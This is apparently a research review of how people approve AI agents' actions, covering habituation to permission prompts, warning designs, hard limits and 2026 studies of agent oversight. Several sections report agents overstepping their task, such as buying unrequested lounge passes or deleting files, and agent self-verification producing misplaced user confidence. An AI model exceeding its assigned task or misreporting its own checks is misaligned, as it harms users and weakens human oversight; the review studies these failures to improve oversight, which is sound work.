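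Average effects are a poor guide here because harmful proposals are rare. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful. Without a preview, the user refuses 3 of the harmful ones. With a preview, the user refuses 8 and approves the same safe proposals. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points, the same as the change on the credit card statements, but the unsafe approval rate falls from 70% to 20%. A preview could also raise refusals by 50 in 1,000 without stopping any harmful actions. Therefore, neither the small effect of calorie labels nor the larger effect of the payday notices shows whether previews will succeed.

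The finding about added-up costs seems likely to apply to people approving an agent's actions too. Borrowers often failed to add up repeated fees even when the money was their own, and an approver has less reason to add up an agent's batches of deletions. This strengthens the case for showing a running total.

The timing of the payday envelopes is less suitable for agents. Borrowers could use the information when they next considered a loan, but a user who learns the scale of a permanent deletion afterwards can only be more careful next time. Even a short gap may matter. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the choice could cancel the notice's effect. An agent that reports early on that it "found 4,120 duplicates" should therefore still show the number beside the approval button.

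## What repeated prompts do to attention

A number beside the approval button doesn't help someone who has stopped reading approval prompts. Users of coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all of them for harmless actions.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's August 2026 test shows that repeated prompts can badly weaken people's attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the command never ran.

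Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of Claude Code's prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so human review would have added very little to it.

Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But about 83% of people approved the dangerous command even early on, so repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers probably already had a habit of clicking yes, since habituation to frequent, harmless notifications can carry over to similar-looking security warnings. Others may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

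Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who gets through 50 prompts may already be a faster and less careful worker.

The fall could also mean either that testers became readier to approve commands in general or that they became worse at telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the ordinary commands in the test, but suppose that testers began by refusing 3% of them, the rate in everyday use. Refusing 17% of dangerous commands then gives a d′ of about 0.9. If testers later refused 5% of dangerous commands and 0.5% of ordinary ones, d′ would still be about 0.9, and only their readiness to approve would have changed. If they still refused 3% of ordinary commands, d′ would have dropped to about 0.2, which would suggest that they had mostly stopped reading.

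The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also comparing manual review with its own product, which it was about to make the default. The test didn't vary the prompt's design, so it can't show whether people would have caught more with a preview of the consequences.

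Anthropic's usage data supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. Users reject 3% of individual permission prompts and 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most commands are safe, so the 3% doesn't establish that many people approve by reflex, as Anthropic thinks it does. If 1 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1% of them. People often reject a plan just to ask for a different approach. Plans also differ from commands in length, timing and frequency, so the gap in rejection rates can't show that the format of a plan makes people more attentive.

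The settings data is more worrying, because a preview can't help people who have turned off the prompt it would appear in. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Responding to Anthropic's article, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

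### Months of reviewing agents' work

Habituation is harder to measure over months because the agents change too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed agent-written code on GitHub at least ten times during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early part of each person's record to 36.8% in the late part. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of the record to 0.79 in the last tenth.

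Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the results. The size of the submissions stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the study didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the year. Better code alone could produce both results, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more often and have less to comment on.

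In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, about 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

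Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Developers who follow security news may be more aware of their own shortcuts, or they may give agents riskier work and so see more prompts. The survey relied on self-reports and can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, it gives little reason to think a general reminder of the dangers would help.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which is also the purpose of an impact preview. But the link may also arise because careful people are more likely to read diffs.

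### Why people stop seeing a warning

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, describes habituation as an automatic process in the brain, so it doesn't require laziness. After someone first sees a warning, the brain keeps a model of it and compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the response weakens. Changing the warning can restore the response, and so can a period without warnings.

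Attention to a repeated warning starts to weaken almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that. The decline was smaller for warnings that changed their appearance.

Over five days, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people as they rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. On average, participants' eyes came to rest on 9.1 places per image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to make up for the decline.

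To see whether this affects behaviour, the same researchers had 102 students install and rank apps on their own Android phones over three weeks. The researchers' app store showed warnings that listed the permissions each app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and more than a third of the warnings included one.

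At first the students rejected 87% of these risky apps. By the end, those who had always seen the same design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. So changing the design prevented about two thirds of the decline, and the benefit lasted for the full three weeks.

In the group whose layout never changed, the listed permissions still differed from app to app, as the count in a preview differs from one deletion to the next. After three weeks, people in that group were installing nearly half of the risky apps. Designers therefore can't rely on changing numbers to keep people reading previews.

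The analysis covered only risky apps, so it can't show whether the changing designs helped students tell risky apps from safe ones or just made them more cautious. The students also saw only about five warnings a day. Someone who answers 50 prompts in an hour would presumably habituate much faster and have less patience with warnings that wobble or change colour.

### Which designs survive repetition

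A designer can also make people deal with the important part of a prompt before they can approve it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) on people they had hired to evaluate online games. One game appeared to need a plug-in, and a window asked for permission to install it. The publisher was either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". In all, 2,277 people saw the window, each in one of 12 designs.

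A separate experiment tested some of these designs by showing them repeatedly. People answered the same window as many times as they could in five minutes. One field in the window showed only how many windows they had dismissed. After many repetitions, the field instead told them to click "No", and the researchers recorded who did so immediately.

| Design | Installed from the real publisher | Installed from the fake publisher | Noticed the change after many repetitions |
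|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a short delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swiping the mouse across the text | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retyping the text | 60% | 32% | 73% |

With the ordinary window, people were about as likely to trust the fake publisher as the real one. The delay and the retyping roughly halved installations from the fake publisher but barely affected installations from the real one. d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, rose from about 0.1 to about 0.7, while general caution changed much less. Designers of previews should want this result, but few warning studies measure both rates in a way that could show it.

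The yellow text did well when people saw it once, but after many repetitions it worked no better than the ordinary window. A company that briefly tested a bright new preview on first-time users could easily overestimate its lasting benefit.

The field that people learned to ignore held a number that kept changing and never mattered. The count in a preview becomes the same kind of number if nearly every action is routine.

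People who notice a problem may still go ahead. Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake publisher's name, 31 installed the software anyway, and 23 of those could later pick the name out of a list. In early trials, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said their antivirus software would protect them. Similarly, a user who has read "4,120" might assume the agent is acting correctly.

Longer delays aren't necessarily better either. In another experiment, the window asked for access to either a website cookie (harmless) or every file on the computer (dangerous). Raising the delay from five seconds to ten cut approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but approvals of the harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 40 people, but they suggest that the extra wait mostly made people less willing to approve either request.

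Everyone in the repetition experiment had seen many windows, so it couldn't measure the effect of repetition itself. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues reran it in *Harder to Ignore?* with both low and high levels of repetition. With the ordinary window, heavier repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the attention-getting designs also became less effective, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not.

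This is the best evidence that any design resists habituation, but the task was artificial and the dialog had no consequences. People who had to retype a figure every day for months might learn to copy it without thinking.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of about £62 million. Their descriptions of what the trader saw are detailed enough to trace the numbers from one screen to the next.

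According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700. The software turned the order into a basket of 349 stock orders.

| What appeared | Size of the order as shown | What the trader did |
|---|---|---|
| A field for the order's value | −58,000,000 | Took it as confirmation and clicked "Execute" |
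| A pop-up with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling | No total | Clicked "Override soft warnings" |
| A final confirmation, after automatic blocks had removed some orders | About $196 billion | Clicked "OK" |

The first figure was wrong because a data feed had failed. The software used −1 as the price of the index, multiplied it by 58 million, and showed almost exactly the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen had the correct value, but the trader checked only this one. Comparing the figure with the intended amount, normally an excellent safeguard, falsely reassured the trader.

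The pop-up mixed 65 warnings that a trader couldn't override with others that a trader could. The most important warning was that the whole basket exceeded $100 million. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), it was at the bottom of the list, and in place of a figure it had a note that the total could not be found "due to lack of market data". The trader could dismiss all the overridable warnings at once without scrolling.

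The final confirmation was short and correctly showed an amount about 3,400 times what the trader intended, but it didn't prevent the mistake. The notices don't establish whether the trader read it or whether habituation was to blame. The PRA says that traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease", but the notices include no count of the warnings this trader usually dismissed.

Orders worth $1.4 billion went through before the trader cancelled the rest about 14 minutes later. Several European share indices fell sharply at the same time, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader, rather than any monitoring team, found the error after opening another system to check a colleague's entry. The trader expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The same person had clicked past $196 billion but responded to this smaller number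 while checking it against a clear expectation.

One case can't show how often such screens fail. A final confirmation may have prevented many mistakes at the firm, and those wouldn't have led to a fine.

### Showing numbers less often

The simplest response to habituation is to ask people less often. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 commands were dangerous. If reading a prompt carefully takes 10 seconds, someone who reads every prompt spends almost 28 hours to see 10 dangerous commands, or nearly three hours for each. Skimming is a fairly reasonable response when dangerous commands are that rare. If an automated check shows the user only the 49 commands it flags, the user needs about eight minutes to see nine dangerous commands, or less than a minute for each. However, the check misses the tenth dangerous command, which runs without anyone seeing it.

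Researchers have tested how the frequency of prompts affects attention, but not for impact previews. In their second set of experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that people noticed more when they had seen fewer windows. In the app study by Vance and colleagues, students' odds of rejecting a risky app were roughly twice as high after a break of a day or more.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a severe action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging for the automated check, but users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the sessions. The comparison also doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

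A preview could apply the same principle to its figures. If an agent deletes two temporary files it created, the software could log this without interrupting anyone. The user would see a count only when an action was large or hard to undo. An organisation would have to check the log now and then, because otherwise nobody would notice if the threshold for showing a count was too high.

### Making unusual numbers look different

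Vance and colleagues changed the appearance of warnings at random, and the benefit lasted three weeks. For previews, it seems better to change the appearance when the number is unusual. If an agent normally deletes 5 to 60 contacts, a deletion of 30 could appear in plain text and a deletion of 4,120 in a different layout, with the normal range beside it. Random changes draw attention to safe and unsafe actions alike, whereas this design would draw it mainly to unusual ones. That should help users tell safe actions from unsafe ones if unusual actions are more dangerous on average, but none of these experiments tested it.

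The threshold for showing a special layout would need to be chosen carefully. Citigroup's software warned about every individual order above $50 million, and one mistaken basket produced hundreds of messages. A special layout that appears several times a day will become as familiar as any other, but if it hardly ever appears, people may take the plain layout as a sign that an action is safe, which would be dangerous if the software had miscounted.

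The prompt could require the user to type the number before the most serious actions. Terraform makes users type "yes" before it destroys everything it manages, but the word is the same every time, so people can learn to type it automatically. Typing "4120" is closer to what Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested, because the user has to find the figure and copy it. This is slow, though, and the prompt would still need a comparison figure, such as the 180 contacts that would remain.

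Retyping has remained effective across repeated prompts only for a short status message. No experiment covered here tested it with a count in an agent's approval prompt.

### Limits that nobody can click through

With a hard limit, the software blocks any action above a certain size, and the person at the prompt can't override it. The FCA believes a limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the Citigroup incident. The firm's New York desk had had a $4 billion limit since 2013, but the London desk had none until 11 days after the error.

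A limit of $4 billion is about 69 times the size of the intended trade, so it would have left plenty of room for ordinary trading. The mistaken order was more than 100 times the limit. Mistakes such as confusing units with dollars, or matching every entry instead of only the duplicates, can be large enough for even a generous limit to stop. But the same limit would have allowed a mistaken order for $3 billion. Limits are good at preventing disasters, but they often miss ordinary errors, so people or automated checks still have to look at the action itself.

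The limit should apply to the running total for a task or a day rather than to each command. Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock order and another on the number of shares. Together they stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion but let through 291 orders worth $196 billion, because each of those was small enough by itself. An agent that deleted contacts in small batches could get past a per-command limit in the same way.

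Some large actions are correct, like the clean-up for the user whose address book held 24 copies of everyone. Users need a way to carry them out, but it shouldn't be another button in the same prompt. Anthropic's check is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A company could instead require a second person to raise the limit, though that person may also start approving requests by habit.

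Limits also tend to loosen over time. In March 2020, when Covid made markets unusually volatile, Citigroup raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the incident more than two years later. An organisation that raises its agents' deletion limit for a one-off migration should make the old limit return automatically.

The evidence for hard limits comes from incidents like this one and from other fields, such as the Texas cities' caps on payday loans, not from a controlled trial with agents. Hard limits also need a rule for missing figures. At Citigroup, the software couldn't calculate the total, so it showed a warning that the trader could dismiss. If preview software can't count the records an agent is about to delete permanently, it should treat the count as over the limit.

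## Experiments on people approving agent actions

Hard limits stop only the largest mistakes, so people still have to answer many approval prompts. In 2026, researchers began to test how different prompt designs affect people's decisions. Their experiments show which parts of a prompt may help and how often people approve actions they never requested.

### One action, four prompts

The study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing an impact preview. It had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. After two practice decisions, each person judged 12 proposed actions, six of them unsafe. The actions involved email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing.

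The plain prompt gave a short description of the action, and the detailed prompt added specifics such as the exact file and recipient. The log added the user's original instructions and a chronological list of the agent's actions so far. The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but quoted the user's instructions first, highlighted the earlier steps that mattered, and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the example from the first section, where the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, the ledger showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke the user's rule.

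The last two columns of this table apply the formulas for d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold for refusing) to each group's pooled decisions:

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 68% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
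| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 82% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People who saw more information approved far fewer unsafe actions and slightly fewer legitimate ones, and took about twice as long. Their sensitivity (d′) rose, which suggests that they got better at telling the two apart. But their response bias (c) also fell towards zero, so they became less inclined to approve actions in general.

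We estimate that if only the threshold had changed between the plain prompt and the ledger, with d′ staying at 1.26, people would have approved about 33% of unsafe actions and 79% of legitimate ones. If only d′ had risen, they would have approved about 45% and 95%, respectively. So caution explains more of the fall in unsafe approvals, while better discrimination explains why legitimate approvals fell so little.

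The evidence that the ledger improved discrimination (d′) over the plain prompt is also weaker than it looks. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in d′ would run from just below 0 to about 1.1. The interval for the fall in c would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, which excludes zero. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions, which are unlikely to be independent.

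Pooling can also distort d′ because people have different thresholds for approving an action. Suppose two reviewers each have a d′ of 2, but one approves nearly all safe actions and half of unsafe ones, while the other approves half of safe actions and almost no unsafe ones. Their pooled d′ is only about 1.3. If the 20 people who used the ledger happened to have more similar thresholds than the 20 who used the plain prompt, the pooled d′ would be higher for the ledger even if its users judged no better.

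### Information and organisation

The log and the ledger contained identical facts, so comparing them tests whether organising the evidence helps reviewers. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the reduction at 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

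The ledger also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file's contents passed through several other files before reaching the attachment.

Adding information had a larger effect than organising it. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the plain prompt. However, the log added both the user's instructions and the agent's history, so the experiment can't show which helped. This matters for design because repeating the instructions takes a line or two, while a history can take a whole screen.

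A test of the software behind the ledger suggests that the user's rules matter a lot. The software tracks where each file came from and checks proposed actions against those rules. With the rules available, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Without them, it caught 30 violations and raised 15 false alarms. People may use the rules differently than the software does, but the result fits the earlier argument for comparing a figure with what the user asked for.

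The volunteers saw only correct statements. In its own test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and gave an inconclusive result for the other six. If it missed a violation, a reviewer would see a clear, well-organised screen that left out the problem. Hossain and colleagues say a necessary next step is to test whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries.

Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than people would see at work. The earlier example had 10 dangerous commands in 10,000. At the rates in the experiment, users of the plain prompt would approve 5.5 of the dangerous commands and refuse about 830 harmless ones. Users of the ledger would approve 2.4 and refuse about 1,400. They would stop three more dangerous commands but also refuse nearly 600 more harmless ones. In practice, people who rarely see a dangerous command would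 probably refuse far fewer commands of both kinds.

The experiment supports telling people what an action will do in light of their instructions. It can't show whether a count such as "4,120 contacts" would help as much, because none of the interfaces was designed to test the effect of showing a number.

### When people set rules in advance

If prompts come too often, users could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands and travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and seven were what Yan calls "overreach", actions that went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

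One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had already allowed eight actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions. A third group set four rules at the start, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They could set each rule to "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

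The group with rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for the group that judged every action and 54% for the group with the model's help. After adjustment, the rules group was 20 percentage points behind the group that judged every action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. Its gap with the group that had the model's help was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

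This happened mainly because people chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant did ask, they usually said yes. The rules group faced 245 overreach actions in total:

| What the rule did | Overreach actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the participant | 199 | 133 approved, 66 refused |
| Allowed the action automatically | 15 | 15 carried out |
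| Blocked the action automatically | 31 | 31 stopped |

Participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without affecting the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know which actions were coming, so it was understandable that most didn't rule any out in advance.

It is less clear why the people who set rules approved more often when asked. They approved 67% of the overreach prompts, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Part of the gap may come from selection, because the strictest people chose "never" and so didn't see some of the prompts. But the approval rate is still 58% if all 31 automatic blocks are counted as refusals. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the serious risks, though Yan didn't test this.

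Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the other groups were complete, so the final comparison wasn't fully randomised. The gap was larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people originally assigned at random, though only 16 of them had set rules.

The experiment measures how often people let an agent go beyond its task. This is only partly the same as how often they approve something they should have refused, because overreach isn't always harmful. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a call many users would appreciate. Someone who approved the lounge pass may have wanted one, especially as the money wasn't real.

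The prompts did include some numbers:

| Overreach action | Judged every action | Model's help | Set rules and was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |

The lounge pass cost about twice as much as the insurance, but people approved the two at fairly similar rates. This could reflect scope insensitivity, but it could also be because the products are different or because a $13 price difference may be too small to care about. A proper test would show one group the insurance at $12 and another the same insurance at $120. Similarly, we can't learn the effect of reversibility labels from the word "permanently" in the timesheet prompt, because nobody saw the same deletion with a backup.

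### Displays that make people more confident

A preview can do harm if it makes people more confident in a wrong decision. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found signs of this in a study of how people check an agent's finished work. Twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed answers from the web agent Magentic-UI, half of which were wrong. They saw some answers with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and others with a new display that also listed each requirement of the task, marked whether the agent had met it, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence.

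| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The reported percentages and averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, equivalent to an unsafe approval rate of 46%. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary record. However, people felt more certain about their mistakes with the new display.

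This is probably because the marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly counted as met. An approval prompt that says "All 4,120 entries verified as duplicates" could have the same effect if the agent did the verifying. A count from software that measures the action independently would avoid this problem.

All of these results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in false confidence barely excludes it. The task also differed from approving an agent's actions, because participants reviewed completed answers to questions and had about five minutes for each. Someone who approves a deletion has less time, and a mistake takes effect at once.

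An earlier study in the same paper, also with 12 people, suggests another cause of misplaced trust. People rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. They often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A description of the process can therefore reassure people about a bad result, which is a reason to show an action's effects instead. The tasks weren't balanced across the displays, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions.

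More generally, people's confidence seems to be a poor guide to how well they oversee agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people felt about equally confident across several tasks, although they found many more defects in some tasks than in others. They ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. In Yan's experiment, people in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that blocked the least overreach.

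The ledger study appears to be an exception, but its evidence on this point is thin. Hossain and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.143 with the ledger. But the score also improves when people make fewer mistakes. If everyone had always stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been about 0.216 and 0.155. Nearly all the improvement could therefore come from higher accuracy, so we can't tell whether the ledger helped people recognise their own mistakes.

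### Prices and return policies

The closest thing to an experiment on figures and reversibility statements comes from online shopping. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) wrote cards describing a product an agent might buy or a hotel room it might book. Most cards varied one feature at a time. For clothing and shoes, the price was 12%, 35%, 60% or 90% of the customer's stated limit, and the item was either a final sale or returnable within 30 days for about $8.

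Fifteen people played the customer and chose one of three options for the agent: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". When a purchase was final, nearly everyone chose "confirm first", and pairs of participants gave the same answer 71% of the time. When only the price changed, pairs agreed 39% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected if they had chosen at random.

This suggests that people largely agree about irreversible purchases but differ widely on what price needs their attention. If that applies to other actions, an organisation could set one policy for permanent changes but might have to let each user choose a spending threshold.

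The answers don't show what people would do when a prompt appears. Someone who chose "confirm first" for a final sale might then have approved every purchase. People also withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers about ordinary purchases, where the item suited the customer, was returnable and had a normal price.

The price range also left out the most informative case, a price above the customer's limit. Shimizu and colleagues later tested such prices on 16 language models, which had bought freely at up to 90% of the limit when their instructions allowed it. At 120% of the limit, they almost never bought. The models responded strongly to whether the price was over the limit and hardly at all to the size of the price. People might do the same, but nobody has tested this. The human sample was also small and informal. Its 15 participants came from the researchers' own network,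 and one of the researchers supplied about a quarter of the answers.

The earlier studies of reversibility didn't test prompts either. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews, but the study didn't provide any. Salerno and colleagues relied on interviews and a survey.

### An experiment on the figures themselves

No published experiment appears to have given people the same agent action with different counts, risk scores or reversibility statements and recorded whether they approved it. Such an experiment is feasible. It would need at least six versions of the prompt:

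| | No statement about undoing | Statement about undoing |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | "Deletes duplicate contacts." | Adds "You can restore them until 4 January." |
| Count | "Deletes 4,120 contacts." | Adds the same sentence |
| Count and comparison | "Deletes 4,120 contacts. You expected about 50." | Adds the same sentence |

Each participant would see one version throughout. Differences between the rows would show the effect of adding the count, and then of adding the comparison to the count. Differences between the columns would show the effect of the statement about whether the action can be undone. For permanent actions, this statement would say that nobody can restore the contacts. The versions without figures should include a neutral extra sentence so that all the prompts are about equally long.

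Half of the harmful actions should have counts far out of line with the request. The other half should have counts that look normal, as when an agent asked to delete about 50 contacts picks the wrong 50. If showing the count makes people approve more of this second type, it is falsely reassuring them. Each type should be split evenly between actions that can be undone and actions that can't. Some of the safe actions should have large counts, because otherwise people could do well by refusing every big number.

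Harmful actions should also be rare. Each person could answer 400 prompts over five days, eight of them for harmful actions. Those eight could include two for each combination of size and reversibility, one in the first half of the prompts and one in the second. The early and late results would then come from the same people, unlike in Anthropic's test. Researchers should rotate which harmful actions come early, in case some are easier to spot.

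Eight harmful actions in 400 prompts is still 20 times the rate in the example with 10 dangerous commands in 10,000. At that lower rate, a person would need to answer 8,000 prompts to see eight. Showing a smaller group just one harmful action in 400 prompts could test whether people become even less careful when danger is rarer.

The ledger study's 20 people per version would not be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 60% to 50% between two versions, researchers would need about 115 people per version, or roughly 700 across all versions, if each person's decisions have a correlation of 0.2. At the speeds in the ledger study, 400 prompts would take each person two to four hours. Such a study would be expensive but realistic, since Anthropic's test used 1,053 people.

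Participants need to have something to lose, whether they refuse too much or approve too much. They could start with a bonus and lose a little of it for each needless refusal, more for approving a harmful action that they can reverse, and much more for approving one that they can't. Even real stakes may not make people read carefully, though. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 people worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving more actions without close review than other developers did.

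The two approval rates would then distinguish several possible results:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals fall and legitimate approvals stay the same | The figure improves judgement |
| Both fall, whatever the count | The figure works as a general warning |
| Unsafe approvals fall only when the comparison is present | People can't judge the count alone |
| The benefit is gone in the second half | People have stopped reading the figure |
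| People refuse more permanent harms and approve more recoverable ones | The statement about undoing directs their caution |

Researchers could also include a "Show the contacts" button and record how often people press it. Someone who checks the list before approving 4,120 deletions is using the preview well, even if the clean-up turns out to be fine. Researchers could also ask people how sure they are, to help detect false confidence. Asking after every prompt would interrupt the routine the experiment is meant to create, so it would be better to ask once at the end of each day, about a few of that day's decisions.

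A final set of prompts could contain wrong figures, such as "100 contacts" for a deletion of 4,120 because the software counted only the first page. People who had learned over five days to rely on an accurate count might approve these prompts more often than people who had never seen one. The increase would show how much harm an occasional counting error could do, and therefore how reliable the software must be before a company shows users a count.
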